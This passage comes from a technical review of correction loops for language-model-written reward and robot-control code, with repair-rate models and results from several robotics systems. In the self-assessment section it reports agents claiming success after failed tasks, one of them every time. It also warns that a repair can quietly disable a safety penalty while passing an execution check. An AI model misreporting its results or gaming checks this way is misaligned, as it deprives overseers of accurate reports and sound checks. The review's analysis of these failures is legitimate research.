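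By comparison, one training run in Sun and colleagues' experiments took between half an hour and about four hours on a single graphics card. A few extra calls to get a sound reward are well worth making if they avoid hours of training on a reward whose safety penalty is always zero.

Diversity also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. At a very low temperature, a new version may be almost the same as the one that failed. Sun and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, while Li and colleagues, who return errors for correction, set it to 0.3. They may have chosen these values for other reasons, but a system that discards code without changing the prompt needs some randomness to get a different result.

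If only the next call matters, repair is the better choice when its chance of success is higher than 1 − p, the chance that a new draft runs. If 13% of drafts fail, as in Xie and colleagues' count, repair has to work more than 87% of the time. That threshold is probably somewhat lower after a failure, because the failure suggests that the task is harder than average. If 88% of drafts fail, repair only has to work more than 12% of the time. This comparison counts only whether the code runs, so a repair that disables a penalty counts as a success.

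Research on other kinds of programs gives reasons both to repair failed code and to sample again. Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues (2025), in *Fully autonomous programming using iterative multi-agent debugging with large language models*, describe a "near-miss syndrome", in which generated code closely resembles a correct solution but fails its tests because of minor errors. Discarding such code wastes a nearly finished program. However, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), working on competitive programming, started from the problem that independent sampling often does better than self-correction for the same amount of computing. To address this, they trained models to make better use of the feedback.

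The finding about sampling may not apply to crashes in reward code. A failed test in a programming contest often shows only that an answer was wrong, while a traceback gives the type of error and the line where it occurred. The finding is also from 2024, and newer models may be better at repair.

A system can also combine the two approaches by writing several drafts, repairing each of them and continuing with the most promising. Grishina and colleagues compare such hybrids with strategies that mainly repair or mainly replace. Tang, Hu and colleagues say the best way to refine code over several rounds is an open question, and note that earlier work used simple greedy or breadth-first strategies. A greedy strategy keeps refining the program that currently looks best, while a breadth-first strategy refines every draft once before refining any of them further.

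The type of error is a reasonable guide to whether to repair reward code or sample again. A missing bracket or a tensor on the wrong device has a small and obvious fix, so repair is quick and unlikely to change the logic. An undefined variable is a reason to check the prompt first. Exceptions during play need the most care because the easiest way to remove them is to catch them and return zero. For these, it makes sense to have the model repair the code, and then to check over several steps that each part of the reward still changes when it should.

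## How many correction rounds help

Xie and colleagues report that execution feedback cut GPT-4's error rate from 10% to near zero, but they don't give a count by round in their main text or error analysis. That count is needed to decide how many rounds to allow. The three retries that Wang and colleagues allow are more than enough if one round fixes nearly all the errors, but they leave one in eight of the original failures if each round fixes only half of what remains.

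### A constant repair rate

The simplest model of the loop has two numbers. A share e of first drafts fails, and each round fixes a fraction a of the functions that still fail. After n rounds, the failing share is

e(1 − a)^n

Xie and colleagues found that 13% of drafts written without an example failed (e = 13%). If each correction round fixes 80% of the drafts that still fail (a = 0.8), the failing share drops to 2.6% after one round, 0.5% after two and 0.1% after three.

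Under the formula, the claim about GPT-4 is also consistent with a wide range of values of a. If "near zero" means 1%, getting from 10% to 1% takes one round when a is 0.9, two when a is 0.68 and three when a is 0.54. The model could therefore be repairing almost everything at the first attempt or failing at nearly half of its repairs.

### Why later rounds fix less

Using the same a for every round assumes that all failures are equally hard to fix. Suppose instead that, of 100 failing functions, 80 have an easy fault, such as a missing bracket, which the model fixes 90% of the time. The other 20 have a hard fault, such as a variable whose real name appears nowhere in the prompt, which the model fixes 10% of the time. The first round fixes 74 functions on average. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are hard, so the second round fixes only 9, or 35%. The third fixes about 2 of the last 17, or 14%.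 The model's success rate on each kind of fault is unchanged, but the overall rate falls because fewer of the remaining faults are easy. About 15 functions still fail after three rounds, compared with 2 if a had stayed at 74%.

Measurements on general programming tasks show a similar decline. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven language models 257 short Python problems from a public collection called MBPP. Each problem comes with tests. When a program failed, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error, and could try again up to four times. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of unsolved problems:

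| Model | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 34 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 35 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 114 | 85 | 78 | 75 | 73 |
| All seven models together | 612 | 334 | 270 | 234 | 225 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 63% of its failures in the first round, then 38%, 19% and 6% of those remaining in each later round. After four rounds, 16 problems were left, whereas a steady 63% repair rate would have left only one or two. Across all seven models, the repair rates were 45%, 19%, 13% and 4%, and the first two rounds produced 88% of the repairs.

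Part of the early gain may have little to do with debugging. On HumanEval, a similar collection of 164 problems, Arimbur attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's low first-draft score to reasoning text that sometimes interfered with extracting its code. A second attempt can remove that problem even if the model understands the program no better than before.

One exception can also hide another, which makes the first round look worse than it was. This version of the Lift Cube reward has two faults:

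```python
def reward(gripper, cube, grasped, height):
    r = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(cube.pos - gripper))
    if grasped:
        r += 1
        r += 1 - np.tanh(5 * abs(goal_height - height))
    return r
```

Here `cube` is already a position, an array of three numbers, so `cube.pos` raises an AttributeError in the second line. Python stops there, before it reaches the undefined `goal_height` in the fifth line. If the model repairs only the second line, a test with `grasped` set to True will then fail at the fifth. The repair was correct, but the function still counts as failing in a round-by-round tally.

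Suppose the model has an 80% chance of fixing the fault in the traceback each round and changes nothing else. A function with one fault then has an 80% chance of running after one round and a 96% chance after two. A function with two faults in a row can't run after one round, but has a 64% chance after two and a 90% chance after three. A model that reads the whole function may notice both faults at once. Still, a traceback that moves to a new fault is a sign of progress, unlike a repeat of the same traceback.

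### A curve for the decline

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to the decline for language models working on HumanEval:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems that the first draft solves, E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt t, and λ is the rate at which effectiveness decays. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts, or about 0.69 / λ.

The decay curve could be fitted to 17 of the 18 models tested, and the fit was excellent for 13. The median decay rate λ was about 0.76, so effectiveness halves in slightly less than one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo decayed fastest, at 1.33, while Qwen2.5-Coder decayed more slowly, at 0.46. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the problems with its first drafts and essentially all of them within two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

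E(t) appears to be the same quantity as a in the simple model, the share of unsolved problems that one more attempt solves. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, initially solved 83.5% of the problems and had a λ of 0.77. Over five rounds, the curve gives repair rates of 39%, 18%, 8%, 4% and 2%, which would bring the total to 92.8%. The reported total is 93.3%.

If the curve continued in the same way, about 7% of the problems would remain unsolved however many rounds Phi-4 had, because the repair rate falls too fast for it to fix every failure. A limit of 20 rounds would therefore solve hardly more problems than a limit of five.

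### Corrections that break other parts

The plain loop stops once the code runs, so it never changes a working function. When a language model writes several linked parts and corrects them together, a repair to one part can break another. Suppose one function collects the simulator's measurements in a list, and the reward function reads the cube's height as `obs[3]`. A repair that turns the list into a dictionary may fix the first function, but the reward function then stops with a KeyError.

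Let b be the chance that a correct part becomes faulty during a round. If a share p of the parts is faulty now, the share after the next round is

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

The first term counts faults that survive and the second counts new ones. The share stops changing when repairs and new faults balance, which happens at

b / (a + b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, this floor is 5.9%. Starting from 13%, the faulty share falls to 7.0% after one round and 6.0% after two, and further rounds barely lower it. If only 2% of the parts are faulty at the start, which is already below the floor, one round of correction raises the share to 5.3%.

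Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this model in *LLMs as MDP Designers* to explain how their system, ARPG, corrects its own work. An MDP (Markov decision process) is formally the set M = {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. ARPG starts from a plain-language task description. A series of language-model agents determines the task's parameters, objective, variables and constraints, then combines them into states, actions and a reward. Other agents then write the simulator code.

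Each agent in the design stage gives its work a confidence score. If the score is low, a correcting agent goes through a checklist and returns a diagnosis, and the original agent revises its part. Parts already accepted stay fixed during the revision, which should keep b low.

The analysis gives each part its own a and b and assumes they stay the same from round to round, which the measured curves above make doubtful for a. It also requires every part to be correct for the design to succeed, so small error floors add up. If each of seven parts has a 94% chance of being correct once the earlier ones are, the whole design is correct only 65% of the time. The analysis's central result is that ARPG beats a rival method if it corrects at least one part better, or breaks it less often, and does no worse on the others. This follows easily from the model, but experiments are needed to show whether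 ARPG meets the condition.

An audit of 50 attempts at a task where a humanoid robot walks forward gives some idea of the real values. ARPG triggered 60 corrections, and the audit compared seven checklist items before and after each one.

| Before correction | Correct afterwards | Faulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 204 faulty items | 130 | 74 |
| 216 correct items | 186 | 30 |

These counts give a = 0.64 and b = 0.14, with a floor of 18%. The faulty share fell from 49% to 25% in the first round. If later rounds had the same rates, it would fall to 19% after the second and 18% after the third. A forecast that ignored new faults would put it at 2% after the third round.

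The audit shows that new faults are common enough to matter, since the agents broke roughly one in seven items that were already correct, but it doesn't test the theory directly. The items concern the design of the task, so getting most of them wrong would never cause a traceback, and items on the same checklist depend on each other. The audit also counts damage within the part being corrected, while b in the theory refers to damage from correcting other parts.

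### Five rounds on a whole simulator environment

Je-Gal and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 in a single attempt with GPT-5.2 given up to five rounds to correct its code using execution errors. The model had to write a complete training environment, including the scene, the robot's observations, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. They ran ten trials for each of five tasks.

| Task | Code ran, single attempt | Code ran, up to five rounds | Policy succeeded, up to five rounds | Policy succeeded, ARPG |
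|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four-legged walking | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Humanoid walking | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Reach a position | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Lift an object | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Execution errors were clearly useful, since no environment ran at first and 31 of 50 ran within five rounds. The value of a can still fall far below the 0.8 in the earlier example. If a is constant across rounds, nine successes in ten after five rounds corresponds to a = 0.37, and three in ten to only 0.07. Long programs can contain more exceptions that hide one another, so the early rounds may have fixed several faults without getting any environment to run.

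On the four tasks other than pole balancing, 21 of 40 environments ran, but only one produced a successful policy. A researcher who did not know which system had written each design judged whether the task it defined was sound. Execution feedback fixed errors in the programs, but the number of sound designs on these four tasks was the same with five rounds as with none.

ARPG's better results may come from its order of work as much as from its corrections. When Je-Gal and colleagues had the agents write all the parts in parallel and kept the correcting agent, no reaching or lifting policy succeeded, although nearly all the code ran. This fits the idea that simultaneous changes interfere with each other. But they did not measure b for the parallel version, and its first drafts may have been worse. With ten trials per task, small differences in these figures could also be due to chance.

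### The same number of calls without repair

New drafts would also have solved some of the problems that repair solves, so a success rate that rises with each round does not prove that repair is the best use of the model calls. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, therefore compared repair with sampling new drafts at an equal budget, counting every program the model wrote, draft or repair. They used 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of harder programming problems.

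When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failed draft once, for up to 20 programs in total, it solved 1.05 times as many tasks as with 20 independent drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs each, for up to 22 programs, it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent drafts. Starting from several different drafts helped more than repairing the same one many times, probably because at least one draft was then close to a correct solution.

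All the repairs in this experiment started from the original draft, so it tested separate repairs of the same draft rather than successive rounds. It also used models from 2023. Olausson and colleagues found that repair succeeded more often when a stronger model or a person gave a better explanation of the fault. Arimbur reports that repair does increasingly well against resampling with newer models, and that even an 8-billion-parameter model now benefits from repair without special training.

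Adnan and Kuhn tested a mixture of the two. They kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation at a point chosen from each model's decay curve, so the model began again with only the original problem. They tried two restart points. The earlier one, which for most models came after a single debugging attempt, improved the final score for seven of nine models and slightly lowered it for the other two. The later one, when effectiveness was predicted to have fallen by 80%, improved the score for all nine.

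Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%, or 16 more problems solved out of 164. Several other gains were only one or two problems. The experiment shows that restarting works better than repairing without restarts. But no group used all six attempts for new drafts, so it doesn't show whether the repairs between restarts helped more than new drafts would have.

### Training models to correct themselves

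Another way to get more from each round is to change the model. Gehring and colleagues trained models to make better use of execution feedback. In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to revise its code without running it. In a single reply, the model writes a program, looks for faults in it and writes a revised version. Only during training does a script run each version against tests, and the reward rises when a revision passes more of them.

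On LiveCodeBench, a collection of difficult programming problems, the original model solved 37.8%. The trained model solved 52.2% without a revision and 54.1% with one. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first drafts. In the simple model's terms, training lowered e far more than it raised a, though this comparison is rough because the two settings used different prompts.

The trained model made exactly one revision on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 problems in another collection. The reward function explains this more simply than the idea that one round is enough. It includes a bonus of 1/n for a correct solution after n revisions, so a second revision halves the bonus, and the model learned to stop after one.

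Training of this kind can't replace running the reward code in the simulator, because the code alone doesn't show which variables the simulator has.

Changing the prompt can also help, and it takes far fewer resources than training. Arimbur found that Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.5 percentage points more from repair when it was prompted to reason through the error before fixing it than when the prompt only gave the error and asked for a correction.

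### What carries over to reward code

Reward code will probably show the same pattern, with a large gain in the first round and much smaller ones after it, though the numbers may differ. In the collections of programming problems, a program that returns a wrong answer counts as a failure, while the correction loop for reward code normally reacts only to crashes. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of undefined names but only about 45% of wrong answers, so reward code should need fewer rounds.

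But undefined names are probably harder to repair in reward code. In a self-contained exercise, an undefined name usually means that the model left out part of its own program, which it can then add. It can't simply add a simulator variable such as `lock_angle`. The low repair rates for GPT-5.2's environments are a reason not to assume that the 77% applies to reward code.

### When to stop

A stopping rule has to compare one more repair with a new draft, on a task where earlier drafts have failed. Suppose a script writes a draft, allows a fixed number of repairs and starts again if they all fail. Its success rate per call, R, is the chance that one cycle produces code that runs, divided by the average number of calls in a cycle. Adding another repair to the cycle raises R only if that repair's own chance of success is higher than R.

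If s = 0.3 and the repair rates are those of the seven models together, 45% for the first repair and 19% for the second, then R is 0.30 without repairs. The first repair is worth adding because its 45% chance of success is higher than that. With it, the cycle succeeds 61.5% of the time and takes 1.7 calls on average, so R rises to 0.36. The second repair's 19% chance is below 0.36, so it is better to start again with a new draft. Even when new drafts almost never run, these rates justify only one repair per draft, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's higher rates justify two.

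The calculation assumes that all calls cost the same and that a new draft restores the repair rate to its first-round value. A new draft helps when the model is stuck on a bad idea, but the second assumption is too optimistic if the rate fell because the task is hard. For six calls, the formula predicts that 6% of tasks remain unsolved after three drafts with one repair each, compared with about 25% after one draft and five repairs. The restarts with Llama 3.1 8B reduced the unsolved share only from 27% to 18%.

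With reward code, another reason to limit successive repairs is that a repair can disable a penalty without causing another error, as in the lava example. If each repair has a 5% chance of doing such damage, the chance of at least one damaged term is 23% after five repairs. A new draft at least starts without the accumulated changes.

For a single reward function, this leads to a short procedure:

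1. Repair the first crash. Allow a second repair if the model is known to be good at them.
2. If the traceback moves to a fault that the earlier one had hidden, start the count again.
3. If the same error returns, discard the draft and ask for a new one. At temperature 0, a model that returns the same code will probably do so again, because its next prompt is identical.
4. After about eight calls in total, stop and show the tracebacks to a person.

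The eight calls allow four drafts with one repair each. In the example with s = 0.3, about 2% of tasks would still fail. The real rate is probably higher, because failures on a hard task tend to repeat. Noticing when an error keeps recurring matters more than the exact limit.

Linked parts need a different rule, because fixing one can damage another. The script should run all the tests after every round and keep the version with the fewest failures. It should also leave passing parts unchanged. At the rates from the humanoid audit, correcting a design in which only 10% of the items are faulty would raise the faulty share to 16%.

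## Correcting programs that control a robot directly

Control code chooses the robot's actions itself, so there is no policy to train and a single rollout can expose a fault. This makes correction much faster, since a bad grasp shows up in seconds while a poor reward may only show up after hours of training. The correction loop also has to detect different failures, because a control program can finish without an exception and still fail to pick up a cube.

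### A failed grasp without a traceback

This control program for Lift Cube is an illustration:

```python
def lift_cube(robot):
    x, y, z = robot.find("cube")
    robot.move_gripper(x, y, z)
    robot.close_gripper()
    robot.move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.2)
```

Suppose the gripper's fingers open to 8 centimetres and the cube is 6 centimetres wide. The fingers fit around the cube if its sides line up with the gripper. But if the cube is turned 45 degrees, it measures 8.5 centimetres across the diagonal, and the fingers land on top of it. Python prints no traceback in either case, so the script has to read the cube's final height from the simulator and return it to the model.

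A height gives the model less information about what went wrong than a traceback does. The position could be wrong, the gripper could be at the wrong angle, or the cube could have slipped. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, attributes the difficulty to code being discrete while physical movement is continuous and partly random.

A repair can also fit the failed scene too closely. If the model adds a fixed 45-degree turn of the wrist, the program lifts the turned cube but fails on the straight one. A better repair reads the cube's angle and turns the gripper to match. Both repairs work in the failed scene, so rerunning only that scene doesn't show which is better. Reward code is less prone to this problem because a policy usually trains on thousands of starting scenes, whereas a control program handles only the variation its code allows for.

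### Code as Policies and Voyager

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to turn commands in everyday language into short Python programs. The programs call ready-made functions that find objects and move the arm. Before a program runs, a script rejects it if it contains import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`. This protects the computer but does not check where the arm will go.

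The system did not return failed programs to the model for correction, although a program could respond to what the robot saw, for example by moving right until the camera detected an apple. In a simulated scene with coloured blocks and bowls, the programs succeeded in 97.2% of trials on multi-step tasks with familiar instructions and objects. On tasks that needed precise spatial reasoning, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, they succeeded in 62% of trials when the instructions and objects were both new. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell beforehand whether a program will be correct.

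Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, added a loop. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for Minecraft agents, whereas in Voyager GPT-4 writes the programs that play the game. After each run it receives up to three kinds of feedback:

- **Execution errors.** One program tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. The error named the missing item, and GPT-4 switched to a wooden axe.
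- **Messages from the game.** A crafting function might report that the player needs two more planks. The developers wrote such messages into the basic functions, and the prompt asks GPT-4 to add its own to the programs it writes.
- **Self-verification.** A second GPT-4 call receives the task and the player's current state, such as the inventory. It judges whether the program achieved the task and, if not, suggests what to change.

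The loop ends when self-verification accepts the result. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. Removing self-verification reduced the number of different items the player found by 73%, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback. Self-verification both gives advice and decides when to stop, so this figure combines the effects of both. It also made mistakes, in one case failing to recognise string in the inventory as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

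### A model's report of success

An agent that judges its own work can end the loop too early. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with the state of a simulated two-room home. The agents controlled an arm on a mobile base by calling functions such as `Move-To`, `Grab` and `Place`. Because the agents did not write code, the experiment concerns self-assessment and not repair.

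One task was to swap a mug and a cube. The arm could hold only one object, so the agent had to put one of them down somewhere else first. At the end the agent reported success or failure, and a script checked where the objects really were.

| Model | Attempts | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |

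DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, and about 75 of those reports were false. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success after some of their failures. Claude 4 Sonnet had no failures to misreport, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more. All four models date from 2025, and Shaji and colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen in compressed versions that may perform worse than the originals. The robot and objects started in the same places every time, so the percentages don't measure how the agents would do in a different room.

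Each agent also saved its reports, including the false ones, to a memory that it could search in later attempts, so it could retrieve a failed plan as an example of a successful one. Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse on the swap as its memory grew, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that mislabelled reports were the cause. Such mislabelling is easy to avoid in a simulator, because a script can read the positions of the mug and cube directly. The script can still be wrong if it defines the goal badly, but it does not depend on the agent's report.

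### A record of every call

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and four American universities, combines a success check from the simulator with much more detailed feedback. The system, also called ASPIRE, records each call that a program makes to find an object, plan a path or move the arm, along with the inputs, the result and camera images from just before and after the call. A coding agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments) chooses which parts of this record to inspect, edits the program and runs it again.

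In one task, a simulated household robot had to fetch a radio from a table. It found the radio but never got close enough to pick it up. The record showed that the search had returned a position, but every attempt to drive there had ended in a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a point within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner rejects as a collision risk. The agent changed the program to try approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio. If the agent had received only the word "failed", it might have spent several rounds adjusting the grasp.

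ASPIRE also saves successful repairs as short notes, called skills, that it can use on later tasks. A separate agent must first reproduce the repair from the note.

#### Results on LIBERO-Pro Long

LIBERO-Pro is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It changes familiar tasks to test whether a robot has learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. Its Long set has ten tasks with several steps each, and each task comes in two versions. One version moves the objects, and the other changes the instruction, for example from putting soup and sauce in a basket to putting cheese and sauce there.

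A number called a seed determines each starting scene. The agent debugged its program on seeds 51 to 65, and Lu and colleagues then tested one final program per task on seeds 1 to 50, which the agent had not used. The first drafts already benefited from skills from 90 other tasks. Without any skills, average success was 0% with moved objects and 9.4% with changed instructions.

Debugging raised average success on the 50 held-out scenes from 22.6% to 43.2% with moved objects, and from 38.3% to 52.0% with changed instructions.

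| Task | Moved objects | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Soup and sauce into a basket | 0% → 22% | 70% → 98% |
| Cheese and butter into a basket | 94% → 94% | 86% → 86% |
| Turn on the stove, add a moka pot | 100% → 100% | 26% → 68% |
| Bowl or bottle into a drawer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Two mugs onto two plates | 32% → 32% | 0% → 0% |
| Book or cup into a desk caddy | 0% → 0% | 26% → 26% |
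| Mug onto a plate, pudding beside it | 0% → 36% | 4% → 34% |
| Soup or ketchup, and cheese, into a basket | 0% → 94% | 70% → 94% |
| Moka pots onto the stove | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Mug into the microwave, close the door | 0% → 54% | 0% → 14% |

Nine of the 20 results improved. Four of the others were already at 86% or higher, and the remaining seven had plenty of room to improve but did not. Five of those stayed at zero. Their scores before and after are identical, probably because the agent found nothing better and kept the original program. Nearly half of the gain with moved objects came from one task, soup and cheese.

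As with other repair loops, sampling the same number of new programs might have produced some of the gain as well.

The results for individual tasks are also unreliable. Lu and colleagues repeated the debugging three times on another LIBERO-Pro set, starting without skills each time. The average was fairly stable, at 59%, 63% and 67%. But the program for opening a middle drawer succeeded on every held-out scene in one repetition and on none in the other two.

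The tasks that stayed at zero were possible with the functions available. When Claude Opus 5.5 did the debugging, average success on the Long set was 97.0% with moved objects and 98.8% with changed instructions. The program for putting the bowl in the drawer went from 0% to 98%. The newer model started with a different set of skills, so the change of model may not explain the whole improvement. Its debugging took about 190 simulator runs and $17 in model fees per task.

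### What fifteen scenes can show

If a program fails in a share r of all possible scenes, it passes 15 random ones with probability

(1 − r)^15

The table gives this probability, and the chance that at least one of ten equally good, independent programs gets a perfect score.

| True failure rate | One program passes all 15 | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 21% | 90% |
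| 20% | 3.5% | 30% |

A program that fails once in ten scenes will therefore often look perfect if the agent tries enough versions and keeps the best. The last column is too high for successive repairs, which are not independent because they share most of their code, but trying more of them still makes a perfect score more likely. Repairing the program on the same scenes used to score it also inflates its score, so a fair estimate needs scenes that the agent did not use to write or choose the program.

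Lu and colleagues also report that this choice can be unsteady. On some tasks they added an evolutionary search, in which the agent writes several new programs per round, based on the best earlier ones. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate, the best programs from five successive rounds succeeded on 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% of the held-out scenes, so someone who stopped after the fourth round would have kept the worst of the five.

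Lu and colleagues used a separate set of 15 validation scenes to choose between the debugged program and the one from the search, but this did not fully solve the problem. The two programs had different held-out scores on 33 tasks, and on 13 of those the program chosen was the worse one. In one case, the chosen program had 8% held-out success and the rejected one had 84%. Chance is very unlikely to explain that choice, because the better program should have solved about 13 of the 15 validation scenes and the other about one. The validation scenes may have differed systematically from the held-out scenes, in which case adding more scenes of the same kind would not have helped.

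### When every program has a perfect score

With stronger models, the development score stops being useful. *MARGIN* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2026) reran ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 on all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks. The final programs passed all 15 development scenes on 78 tasks and succeeded in 98.2% of 4,000 held-out rollouts. Of the 73 held-out failures, 53 came from programs that had passed all 15 development scenes.

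ASPIRE replaces its current program only if a candidate solves more of the 15 development scenes. Once the current program solves all 15, ASPIRE rejects every revision, whether it would halve the failures on new scenes or double them. The current program had already solved all 15 in 69% of 304 decisions.

The same arithmetic can save rollouts. A candidate that has solved k of the first n scenes can score at most k + (15 − n), so a script can stop testing it as soon as this maximum is no higher than the current program's score. If the current program has solved 12 scenes, testing stops after the candidate's third failure. No candidate needs to be run if the current program has solved all 15. On a fixed list of 170 candidates, the rule cut the number of rollouts from 2,550 to 1,186 without changing which programs were chosen.

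Testing on more random scenes would eventually show which programs are better, but the remaining failures are rare. The programs with perfect development scores failed in about 1.4% of held-out rollouts. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 0.7% would take roughly 3,300 scenes per program.

#### The near-miss margin

Duan and colleagues instead use the number of steps that each successful rollout took. The simulator stops a rollout after 1,000 steps. For a program P that takes T steps in scene s, the near-miss margin is

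m(P) = the smallest value of 1 − T/1000 over the successful development scenes

If the slowest success took 990 steps, the margin is 0.01. Repeated grasps and detours use up steps, so a program that barely finishes in one scene may run out of time in a slightly harder one. In one pair of programs with perfect scores, the program with a margin of 0.01 failed in 5 of 30 new scenes, while the one with a much larger margin failed in none. The system calculates the margin from rollouts it has already recorded, so it doesn't need to run any more.

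Duan and colleagues tested the margin on 72 programs with perfect scores, running each in 30 new scenes. The 15 programs with margins below 0.25 failed in 4.0% of rollouts, compared with 1.35% for the rest. In a random pair of one program that failed in a new scene and one that did not, the failing program has the lower margin about 77% of the time. When both programs come from the same set of tasks, the figure drops to 69%. The margin therefore predicts failure partly by identifying the harder sets, which a developer would probably know already.

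#### Faster programs, but hardly more reliable ones

The system, also called MARGIN, prompts the model to shorten programs that have a perfect score and a low margin. The model might combine two movements or remove an unnecessary stop. MARGIN accepts a revision only if it still solves all 15 development scenes and raises the margin by at least 0.02, which is 20 steps. The first round covered 15 tasks, and the second added 22 with somewhat higher margins. The model made two independent revisions of each program, and Duan and colleagues tested the results on 50 unseen scenes.

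| | Round 1, 15 tasks | Round 2, 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 776 → 693 | 648 → 550 |
| Success | 94.0% → 94.8% | 97.5% → 97.7% |
| Failures near the step limit | 3.3% → 0.8% | 0.8% → 0.1% |
| Other failures | 2.7% → 4.4% | 1.7% → 2.1% |

The programs became 10.7% faster in the first round and about 15% faster in the second. Success barely changed, and the 95% intervals for the change include zero in both rounds. This may be because fewer rollouts ran out of time but more failed in other ways, as the last two rows show. Some of the movements that the model removed may have made the grasp or placement more secure. The margin measures only time, so the acceptance rule could not detect a less secure grasp or placement unless it caused a failure in one of the 15 development scenes.

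A direct comparison can catch some of these losses. Duan and colleagues ran the old and new versions of each program on 20 further scenes and rejected the new version if it lost more scenes than it gained. Testing all 74 second-round revisions this way took 2,960 extra rollouts. On the final test scenes, the new program failed where the old one had succeeded in 0.43% of rollouts, down from 0.68% without the extra test. It succeeded where the old one had failed in 0.81% of rollouts, down from 0.89%, because the test also rejected some useful revisions. The net gain in success over the old programs still rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.4 percentage points.

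## Using training results when the code runs but the agent does not learn

Reward code can run without error and still train an arm that never lifts the cube. The language model then has no traceback to work from, so several systems use results from the training run to tell it what went wrong.

A second, slower loop around the correction loop uses training results to improve the reward code. A script trains a policy with reward code that has passed the execution check. It records how often the policy succeeds and how much each part of the reward contributes to the total, summarizes the records in a short text, and sends the text and the code to the model with a request for a better function.

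### Eureka's search

Ma and colleagues built the best-known version in 2023. Their system, Eureka, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task in words and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state variables. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A script trains one policy with each function that runs, using a common training algorithm called PPO.
3. The fitness function F scores each policy.
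4. The script picks the reward function with the highest score and summarises its training run.
5. GPT-4 receives that function and the summary, and writes 16 variations. The script trains and scores these in the same way.
6. After five batches of 16, the search returns the best function from any batch.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task because a search that begins with a poor batch can get stuck. The five runs produced up to 400 reward functions per task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards. The prompt contains only the latest winning reward function and its summary, so GPT-4 may repeat earlier ideas that failed.

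F is a short formula that comes with each task:

| Task | Fitness function |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Time before the pole falls |
| Fly a quadcopter to a point | Minus the remaining distance |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if it is open by more than 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Make a humanoid run | Progress since the previous step |
| Turn an object in a robot hand | Number of target orientations reached in a row |

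Some of these would make poor training rewards. The cabinet formula, for example, pays nothing until the cabinet is open.

Each reward function must return its parts as well as their total. The summary gives ten values of each part from across training, along with F and episode length. The prompt also includes advice on interpreting these values. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If one part hardly changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop that part. If one part is far larger than the others, GPT-4 should shrink it.

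In a search for a reward function that would make a humanoid run, one candidate gave e^v for forward speed v and e^h for torso height h. During training, the speed part rose from 1 to 204, while the height part stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height part had little effect. It changed the two parts to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10) and added a penalty for energetic movements, and the best F score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. At a speed of 5 and a height of 1.2, the old function gives 148 for speed and 3.3 for height, while the new one gives 2.7 and 1.1. The height part therefore rises from 2% to 29% of the sum of the two.

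GPT-4's edits were not always this sensible. For a robot hand that turns an object, it added a penalty of e^(−10(ω − 5)) when the object's spin speed, ω, exceeded 5. This penalty is about 0.9 at a speed of 5.01 but less than 0.01 at 5.5, so spinning much too fast is barely penalized. The F score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate and keeps the best of 16, so a rise of this size may be partly luck and may be unrelated to the reason given for the edit.

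### Eureka's results

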